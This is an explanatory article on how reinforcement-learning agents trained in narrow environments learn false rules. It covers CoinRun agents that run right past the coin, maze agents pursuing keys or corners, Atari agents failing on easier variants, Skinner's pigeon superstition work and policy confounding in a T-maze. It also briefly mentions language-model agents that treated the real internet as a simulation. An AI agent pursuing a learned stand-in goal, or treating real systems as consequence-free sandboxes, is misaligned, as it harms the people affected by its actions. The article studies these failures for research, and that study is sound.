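# Spurious correlations learned by agents in narrow training environments

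## How narrow experience teaches an agent a false rule

In machine learning, a *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature of a situation and success that holds during training but does not reflect what causes the success. Systems that learn by acting tend to pick up such links when they train in a narrow environment, such as one style of game level, one simulator, or a single collection of recorded drives. They perform well there but fail, sometimes strangely, where the link no longer holds. Researchers have documented this pattern in a 2-D platform game, mazes, cars, robots, sequence models trained on taxi routes, and language-model agents that mistook the real internet for a simulation in 2026.

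### Agents, rewards and policies

A robot vacuum cleaner that has to find its way back to its charger is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and learns from the results. Its *environment* is everything it observes and acts on, including the rooms, the rugs, the charger and the cat. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Designers attach a *reward*, a number, to the outcomes they want, such as one point for docking before the battery runs flat. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) then makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. An *episode* is a single attempt from start to finish.

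The robot may also acquire a *world model*, meaning what it has learned about how its surroundings work, such as that rugs slow its wheels or that the charger stays in place overnight. Some systems store this knowledge explicitly, as a map or a program that predicts what comes next, while in others an observer has to infer it from their behavior.

In formal terms, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, state the objective as finding the policy with the highest expected value of

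R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is the state of the environment at each step, a is the action taken, R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In practice, the learner estimates this value from the situations it meets. The *training distribution* is the range of those situations and how often each occurs. Situations outside it contribute nothing to the estimate.

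### Two rules, one score

Suppose the robot starts every episode in the front hall and must turn left or right. The charger emits a faint infrared beam, so turning towards the beam is a sound rule. But in the training homes, the charger happens to be on the left whenever the hall has a carpet and on the right whenever the floor is bare. The rule "left on carpet, right on bare floor" therefore also reaches the charger every time. Both rules pick the same action in every state the robot meets, so every term in the sum above is the same for both, as is the total. The carpet rule is therefore no worse than the beam rule by the only standard used in training.

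*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training domain. The paper compares this to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for preferring one. It is about systems that label inputs, such as those that assign diagnoses to scans, but the argument also applies to agents. If the procedure responds only to performance in training, the task does not determine which of the equally good rules an agent learns.

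When several rules fit an agent's training experience, its built-in preferences, or *inductive biases*, help determine which one it learns. Every learning system has these biases, which come from the design of its network, its random starting values and the algorithm that trains it. A robot whose network picks up floor texture sooner than a weak infrared signal will tend to learn a rule based on the carpet.

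D'Amour and colleagues tested how much such accidents matter. They took production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and retrained them with changes that should make no difference, such as a new random seed. The copies scored alike on ordinary held-out data but differently on *stress tests*, which probe specific behaviours that the ordinary test leaves out. A mismatch between training and use can't by itself explain these differences, because it would have given every copy the same defect.

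Such mismatches do occur, and they can make a false rule score better than the true one during training. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they took to be cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on things no photograph shows, so a classifier had to use it to maximise its training score. By contrast, a robot that relied on the carpet earned the same reward as one that relied on the infrared beam, so training had no means of picking out the right rule.

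The carpet rule causes no errors until the robot enters a home with a carpeted hall and a charger on the right. A difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use is called a *distribution shift*. A shift exposes a false rule only if it breaks the correlation the rule depends on, so new wallpaper would leave this one working. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to treat a blue sky as a sign of safety.

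### How many false rules survive

The carpet may seem an unlucky accident. A small calculation shows how ordinary such accidents are when environments are few.

Give each home 20 features that have nothing to do with the charger and that take a yes or a no: carpet in the hall, mirror by the door, and so on. A fair coin settles each feature once per home, and after that it stays fixed. Read "yes" as "turn left" and "no" as "turn right". In any one home a given feature points the right way with probability 1/2, and in all of *k* homes with probability 2^-k. After 5 homes, the expected number of irrelevant features that have matched the right answer everywhere is

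20 × 2^-5 = 0.625

and the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − (31/32)^20, about 47 per cent. After 20 homes the expected number is 20 × 2^-20, or roughly 0.00002.

Running more episodes in the same five homes does not help. The carpets are the same in the millionth episode as in the first, so a feature that matched in all five homes keeps matching, and the expected number of such features stays at 0.625. Testing in those homes would not expose the false rule either, because an agent following it would get a perfect score. Adding homes would lower the expected number, because each home is an independent draw of the features.

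An agent with a camera can detect far more than 20 features. With a million, an average of about one irrelevant feature would still fit perfectly by chance after 20 homes. Each further home halves that number, so after 30 homes it would be below 0.001. Rules that combine features can also fit by chance. There are 190 pairs among 20 features, and the rule "turn left if the carpet and the mirror are both present or both absent" is as likely to fit by chance as a rule based on the carpet alone. After 5 homes, about six such pair rules should fit perfectly. The more elaborate the rules a learner can represent, the more it depends on a bias towards simple ones, which helps only if the true rule is simple in the learner's own representation.

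The coin is also a generous assumption, because it guarantees that every feature will eventually appear away from the charger. Suppose instead that the manufacturer fits out all the training homes and its technicians always place the wireless router next to the charger. "Drive to the router" and "drive to the charger" then produce the same journey in every home. The factor of 1/2 per home becomes 1, and more episodes or more homes can't expose the difference unless someone moves the router away from the charger in some of them. D'Amour and colleagues connect this situation to a lack of *positivity*, the requirement in causal statistics that every combination of circumstances one wants to compare has some chance of occurring.

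### Where the word "superstition" comes from

Writers on learning call a rule of action based on a spurious correlation *superstitious*, a usage that goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct ritual. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum.

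Skinner attributed the pigeons' habits to accidental reward. If a bird happens to be doing something when food appears, it does that thing more often, which makes it more likely to be doing it when the next food arrives. The pigeon, he wrote, "behaves as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food, and he compared it with card players who have rituals for changing their luck. One bird, fed by a timer once a minute, began hopping from foot to foot. After Skinner switched the timer off, it hopped more than 10,000 times before nearly stopping.

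In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's procedure but kept much closer records, with an observer pressing buttons to log what each bird did and when. Four pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Three of the four spent their first sessions mainly with their heads in the feeder, the behaviour that coincided with food most often. Skinner's account predicts that this behaviour should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and the birds began pecking at the wall around the feeder instead. One bird switched between the seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked before, and by the end all four birds were pecking.

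Pigeons peck at food, and Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the birds had brought this behaviour to the experiment. On their view, reward only selects among behaviours that the animal already produces, so there is little or no selection when reward does not depend on behaviour. They compared this to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for colour. The last generation would be white because the first was, and nobody would attribute its colour to "accidental selection". They allowed that an animal with only a few instances to go on might be briefly misled, but thought this a poor explanation of a lasting habit.

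Later work has mostly gone against Skinner's view that accidental reward produces the behaviour, but has not settled what does. *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reported that four birds behaved almost identically, which chance pairings would be unlikely to produce. The birds paced along the feeder wall, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts, but never pecked it in that first experiment. *Superstition revisited* (Fernandez and Timberlake, 2020) found foraging behaviour typical of the species, and no individual rituals, in pigeons, doves and bantam chickens. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that it does not support accidental reward as the explanation.

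Some evidence supports Skinner. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) cites studies in which three earned rewards were enough to keep a response going after food no longer depended on it. In the paper's own experiment, six pigeons chose between two keys to report whether they had caused an event. They were most accurate when the event was a light going off and least accurate when it was food arriving. They favoured the "I caused it" key only when they already preferred the side it was on, so Gomes-Ng and colleagues attributed superstitious behaviour more to bias than to an inability to detect causes.

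Both pigeon papers are useful for understanding artificial agents. Skinner's account is close to a literal description of an RL algorithm, which does raise the probability of whatever preceded the reward, whether or not it caused the reward. But chance pairings average out if the agent has enough episodes and tries enough different things. The links that never break in training remain, and Staddon and Simmelhag's mice are a better guide to those, because when the reward is the same either way, what gets learned depends on the learner.

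In 1957, Morse and Skinner described a variant that is even closer to the example of the carpet in the hall. A stimulus that is present when a response is rewarded can gain control over that response "even though its presence at reinforcement is adventitious" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*). They called this a sensory superstition.

### Three sources of false rules

*The environment is too uniform.* The robot with five homes is one example. The best-known is CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so agents learned to run right rather than to collect the coin.

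*The behaviour that produces the experience is too uniform.* A varied environment does not help an agent that always takes the same path through it, because the agent sees only what lies on that path. A spurious correlation created by an agent's own habits is called *policy confounding*. An agent that learns from a teacher's behaviour can also pick up spurious correlations created by the teacher's habits. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues use the example of doctors who sense which patients are gravely ill and treat them more aggressively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients are severe cases, and that treatment raises survival from 20 to 40 per cent among them and from 80 to 90 per cent among the mild cases. If doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, the records will show 50 per cent survival with treatment and 68 per cent without. An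 agent that learned from those records without knowing severity would withhold a treatment that improves survival in both groups. If treatment had been assigned at random, survival would have been 65 per cent with treatment and 50 per cent without.

Causal statistics uses the *do*-operator to distinguish setting an action from observing it. E[R | s, a] is the expected reward given that somebody took action a in state s, and it mixes the effect of the action with the reasons for taking it. E[R | s, do(a)] is the expected reward if one sets the action regardless of those reasons. An agent that experiments can estimate E[R | s, do(a)], but one that only watches a teacher gets E[R | s, a]. The two are equal only if no hidden factor influences both the teacher's choice and the outcome.

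*The environment is artificial.* A simulator may have the same friction on every floor. A *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be cut off from real systems, may contain companies with no customers and servers whose failure hurts nobody. Like the router beside the charger, these properties are present in every episode, however many levels or tasks the designers generate. An agent can learn to rely on them without ever losing reward during training, and the first case in which relying on them fails may come in the real world.

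## CoinRun: agents that learn to run right instead of collecting the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past lava, saws and moving monsters, all of which kill on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character takes the coin, dies or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on the character.

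*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. Researchers at the time usually tested an agent on the same levels it had trained on, so a high score could come from memorizing those levels as easily as from skill. In CoinRun, a program generates each level from a numerical seed. It draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, then chooses how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, so researchers can always set aside levels that an agent has not seen.

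### How success grows with the number of levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight each trained on a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new level every time, about 2 million in all. Each agent then played thousands of episodes on its training levels and on new ones, with no further learning. The researchers repeated the experiment five times and ran it with two neural networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one. The table gives the average percentage of levels that the agents solved.

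| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new levels. This gap closed as the number of training levels grew, and the deeper network needed fewer levels to close it than the small one. Standard methods against overfitting, such as covering parts of the picture with randomly coloured rectangles, also helped agents trained on only 500 levels. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these methods.

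The coin was at the far right in all of these training and test levels. The curve therefore measures how well an agent crosses a level, and an agent that just runs right could score as well as one that goes to the coin. As with the router beside the charger, adding more levels of the same kind cannot distinguish between these two rules.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels where the coin was in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

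In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous, since an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes. They also suggest that it requires a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that matches the intended goal during training. Cobbe's curve shows how these skills depend on the number of training levels. An agent trained on 100 levels often dies before it matters which goal it has learned, while one trained on 100,000 can reach the end of almost any level and so has the skills to pursue the wrong goal.

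The researchers measured the two failures in CoinRun separately. On levels like those in training, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level. On levels where the coin had been moved, they counted how often the agent missed the coin but still reached the end.

They also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. If the path comes from something that pursues a goal, its probability is

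p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

where R runs over the possible goals, η(R) is the prior weight of each goal, and p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent pursuing R would take that path. The rival explanation is a *device*, a fixed table of reactions with no goal behind it, and a similar sum over possible devices gives p_device(τ). A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment while its paths are, on average, more probable under the first sum than under the second.

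Langosco and colleagues tried this test on artificial paths across a small grid. The estimated probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that went straight to the goal's former location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation is intractable in a game as large as CoinRun, so the diagnosis there is based on observing where the agents go.

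### What the agents had learned instead

The CoinRun agent's behavior in the training levels fits two rules, "run right" and "go to the tall wall at the end." To test which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The algorithm trains an *actor*, which chooses the moves, together with a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Both trained on the same coins but learned different stand-ins for the coin. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell, while the actor carried on past it. So the critic had learned to assign high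 value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests, since the agent needs a key before it can open any chest.

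Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in a maze experiment that appeared to show an agent preferring colour to shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. However, shrinking the image to the agent's resolution erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so the agent often could not see the line.

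The researchers built a cleaner version of the environment, with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. Training an agent in it took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents. They measured an agent's preference as the share of test mazes in which it reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object runs into the other first by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent counts as a full preference.

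The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most reached the yellow gem before the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers swapped the red line for a green one, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Most still navigated well.

The likely reason is that the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot detect a green line, so it heads for the gem. Both objects are visible in the green grid, where the line looks exactly as it did in training. Training does not favor either grid, and on a plain black background another 100 agents split roughly evenly between a red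 line and a green one.

This accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour over shape. Across those agents, the preference between the red and green lines explained only 56 per cent of the variation in the preference between the red line and the yellow gem. Another 100 agents were trained on a pure red line, which appears in only one grid, so they should have behaved alike. But they too split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this.

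They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. D'Amour and colleagues had shown that retraining with a new seed can change how a classifier performs on stress tests. Here, the seed changed which object a competent agent went to. A researcher who tests one agent may therefore learn little about another trained the same way with a different seed.

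It is an open question whether anyone can predict such outcomes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem of forecasting what an agent will do in new environments from how it was trained. The study covers more than 100 training procedures and tests the agents from each in more than 250 new environments.

### Why a few levels with a moved coin can be enough

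The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

Moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels can determine whether the agent learns to run right or to collect the coin, because the other 98 per cent reward both rules equally and so favour neither. Only a level with a moved coin can favour one rule, and it always favours collecting the coin.

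The size of the incentive is easy to estimate. A character that runs right will hit some randomly placed coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured this with a crude script that only moves and jumps to the right, and it got the coin in 55.5 per cent of levels. It therefore missed 44.5 per cent. If 2 per cent of training levels have a moved coin, a policy with that miss rate gives up

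0.02 × 0.445 ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 per cent of the available reward. That is little, but it is a steady loss, and 200 million steps leave plenty of time to learn from it. The better rule is also only a modest addition to the old one. Coins lie to the right of the start anyway, so the agent can keep running right and add a detour when a coin appears.

The same arithmetic may explain why some failures remain. Suppose an agent has learned to take nine out of ten moved coins. Missing the tenth reduces its reward by 0.2 per cent, which is less than it would gain by dying slightly less often, so the pressure to fix the failure is weak. Lack of memory may also contribute. These agents choose each move from the current picture alone, so once a missed coin has scrolled out of view, they cannot tell whether they have passed it or it still lies ahead.

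Agents can hit the coin by accident, which also makes it hard to tell whether the original agents ignored it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. But Armstrong and colleagues trained a similar agent that scored 59.1 per cent, compared with 55.5 for their script, and they think it plausible that the agent was just better at staying alive. When they watched it play, it went straight past the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

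The amount of variation needed depends on its kind, so two per cent will not be enough in every environment. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse always found its cheese in the top right corner during training, and at test it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This makes sense because "go to the corner" still nearly works in every maze when the cheese is always close to it, whereas a coin in a random place can make "run right" fail outright.

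In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried much smaller shares, from 10 per cent down to 0.001 per cent, in three maze games: one with the cheese usually in a corner, one with the cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can lose reward there by pursuing the stand-in. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in the corner and key games still pursued the stand-in unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the mix. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough.

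Their first theorem explains why such thresholds can exist. Suppose each level's reward is scaled to between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible average reward. If α ≤ ε, it may stop at the policy with the wrong goal.

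The loss can be far larger after training. If a share β of levels is distinguishing and following the stand-in loses more than C on each, the average loss exceeds βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy that lost at most 0.01 in training loses more than 0.5 afterwards. The theorem proves only that this can happen. Which acceptable policy training produces still depends on the learner's biases and, as the colour experiments show, sometimes on the seed.

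### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If distinguishing levels are rare, one can try to find them and train on them more often. The difficulty is that nobody may know in advance which levels they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to search for them through *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible result on a level and the result that the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

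Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that selects levels for high regret will therefore keep selecting mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse goes to the cheese, even if the designers never thought of the corner as a problem.

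Training of this kind aims for *minimax expected regret*, which means finding the policy whose highest expected regret on any mix of levels is as low as possible. A second theorem shows why this would work if done well. In the basic setting the policy sees the whole level, so a single policy can in principle play every level perfectly, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including any it meets in use, regardless of the share α.

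Existing methods only approximate this ideal. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. Another also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce more like them. In the corner game, both methods taught the mouse to go to the cheese when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training failed at that share. The editing method did best when it used exact regret values from an algorithm that solves each maze. It then worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

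The best possible score on a level is rarely known exactly outside mazes, so the usual substitute is the highest score the agent has ever achieved on that level. In the key game, high scores are hard to get by chance when chests are scarce, so this estimate stayed too low and the difficult levels did not stand out. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

The remedy also requires that someone can generate the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. If the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, a search for high-regret levels cannot find any distinguishing ones. In the mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues got the editing method to work with no distinguishing levels in the original mix, but only when the edits could create them.

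### Working out the goal from levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues studied an agent that can observe the new levels but gets no reward there. Their method, *concept extrapolation*, assumes that the training levels leave the goal ambiguous. The agent first trains as usual, with the coin at the right. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins and stores the images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compares these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the training data. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

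A cautious version of the agent pursues the average of the two candidate rewards. It got the coin in 65.4 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. In the other version, a person sees two pictures, each showing what typically scores highly under one of the candidates, and picks the right one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. This version got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels and, unlike the standard agent, turned back for coins it had jumped over.

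The gain is real, but the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper has no comparison with an agent trained on moved coins and real rewards, so we can't easily tell how many of those misses come from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from lava and monsters. The algorithm also belongs to a company, Aligned AI, which makes the result difficult for others to check. The experiment does support the narrower claim that once a system has isolated the two candidate goals, a single answer from a person is enough to choose between them. Isolating them is the hard part, and CoinRun had one obvious pair to find.

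### Atari agents on easier versions of their games

CoinRun and the mazes are small games that researchers altered to produce the failure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures in agents that others had trained on ordinary Atari games, often to well above human scores. They edited the memory of the running game to make more than 224 variants of 33 games. Most variants make the game easier or change only its appearance, so added difficulty cannot explain a lower score on them.

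In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to where the ball is. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents use the paddle's position to track the ball. In the variant, the computer's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball.

The table shows scores for two kinds of agent, DQN and IMPALA, and for people on the original game and the variant. DQN is the 2015 algorithm that first learned many Atari games from the screen alone, and IMPALA is a later system that trains on many copies of a game at once.

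| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball leaves it | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Riverraid: shooting only at unavoidable obstacles | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
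| Ms Pacman: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Delfosse and colleagues express a drop in score as a share of the agent's lead over random play, so an agent with a 100 per cent drop does no better than random. DQN lost about 86 per cent in Pong by that measure. IMPALA held up best of the agents that learn from raw pixels, but it still lost more than half its lead on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people. It did cope with the stationary cars in Freeway, and its score in a variant of Asterix rose from about 3,500 to 240,000, though random play's score also rose about ninefold there. People improved on 13 of the 15 games and did worse on two, including Ms Pacman.

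The comparison somewhat favours people. They practised the original for at least 10 minutes, played it for another 15, and always played the variant last, with 15 minutes to get used to it. The agents could not learn during the test. People were also poor at most of the originals, so they had more room to improve. These differences do not explain why an agent that scores 27 on a busy road scores nothing when the cars have stopped.

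It is less clear how many of these failures are goal misgeneralization in Langosco's sense. The Pong agent is probably still trying to return the ball but can no longer locate it, which would be a capability failure caused by relying on a spurious correlation. Kangaroo looks more like CoinRun. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey at the top of the screen, but punching monkeys also earns points, and Delfosse and colleagues observe that agents prioritize fighting over the rescue. When the monkeys were removed, leaving the way clear, most of the agents scored almost nothing. A low score alone doesn't distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one that has stopped acting sensibly, so Langosco's team counted the two outcomes separately.

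The same study also tested a different remedy, changing what the agent sees. Some agents received only the outlines or positions of objects instead of the full image. This removes colour as a cue, and it protected agents against colour changes. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, an agent that learned from pixels fell from 391 points to 4, while one that saw only object masks went from 259 to 256. The remedy helped much less when the gameplay changed. When the enemies were removed from Kangaroo, the agent with object masks fell from 8,425 points to zero.

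## Maze and game agents misled by their own habits

In CoinRun, the designers put the coin in the same place in every level. An agent can also narrow its own experience, even in a varied environment. Early in training, it acts more or less at random and sees many different situations. As it learns which actions earn reward, it repeats them, until it follows nearly the same path in every episode. Features of that path then start to predict reward, because the agent no longer encounters them anywhere else.

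### Paying a banker and running to a corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained agents on small arcade games whose rewards lead a learner away from the best strategy. In one game, Invest, the player collects a few coins and can then give points to three bankers by walking into them. A banker takes the points, disappears, and later returns with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. The red banker is the most profitable, at about 0.13 points per step against 0.07 for green and 0.06 for blue, but the best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible.

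The researchers trained five agents from different random seeds with A2C, a standard RL algorithm. All five learned to collect the coins, pay the green banker, then run to a corner on the far right and wait there. When the banker reappeared, they ran back, paid him again and returned to the corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting beside the banker would have earned more, because they could have reinvested at once.

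The run to the corner takes about as long as the banker's absence, so the agent arrived there just as the payout came. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent wandered off after an early payment, happened to be in the corner when the money came, and learned to expect a reward from paying the banker and then touching the far tile. When they repeated the training, the agent developed the same habit with a different spot.

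They compare this to Skinner's pigeons, but only the trip to the corner is superstitious. Paying the banker causes the payout, so an agent that stopped paying would soon earn less. An agent that always waits in the corner never sees the money arrive while it is somewhere else, so its experience gives it little reason to stop going there.

The agents' scores during training show a second way they narrowed their experience. At first they bumped into all three bankers by accident and did fairly well. But paying a banker immediately lowers the score, so they learned to avoid the blue banker, then the red one and finally the green one. They went back to the green banker once they could predict his return, but never to the red one, so they could not find out that he offers the best deal. The trained agents averaged 69.6 points. Of six planning programs that could look ahead using a simulator of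 the game, the best averaged 190 and the other five scored below 18.

In another game, flowers are worth up to 10 points if the player lets them grow. The agents became so quick at collecting the flowers that the flowers no longer had time to grow, and the agents' scores fell. The agents had earned more when they were slower, but their recent experience contained only small flowers.

Bontrager and colleagues identified the corner habit by watching replays. They did not intervene, for example by blocking the corner to see what the agent would do without it.

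### A maze in which position replaces memory

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2024) tested trained agents in mazes built to push them off their usual path. They coined the term *policy confounding*. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze.

1. At the start, the agent sees a signal that is either green or purple. The signal is not visible anywhere else in the maze.
2. The agent has to walk to the right-hand end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. It earns +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other. Each step on the way costs 0.1, so short paths are better.
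3. An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal until the end, because it could be anywhere in the maze with either colour in mind. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so it is able to remember.
4. With practice, the agent settles on one short path for each colour. On green it moves up and follows the top of the maze, and on purple it moves down and follows the bottom.
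5. From the second step on, its position now reveals the signal. If it is at the top, the signal must have been green. The rule "at the top, go to the green goal" earns exactly as much as "go to the goal that matches the signal", and it requires no memory.

Other paths through the maze are just as short, but the agent can forget the signal only if the paths it takes for the two colours don't overlap. If the paths shared a cell, the agent would still need to remember the signal there.

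The researchers then tested the agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from the top path to the bottom one or vice versa. If the signal was green and the agent slips to the bottom, it can still head for the green goal if it remembers the signal, but an agent that relies on its position continues along the bottom to the purple goal and loses a point. A single slip always sends an agent that relies on position to the wrong goal, so it does worse than it would by guessing.

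Suau and colleagues tested the agents at intervals during training and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. With PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the average return in the icy maze rose at first along with the return in the ordinary maze, then began to fall when the agents committed to particular paths. The paper plots this drop without stating its size, but confusing the two goals lowers the return by 2 points per episode.

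The timing suggests that the agents had learned to use the signal and later stopped, and a second test supports this. The researchers took the observations an agent would have at each position, switched the remembered signal from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. Before training, the switch made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right-hand corner, where the agent has to choose a goal. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. Over the same period, the signal's effect kept growing at the start, where the agent chooses between its two paths.

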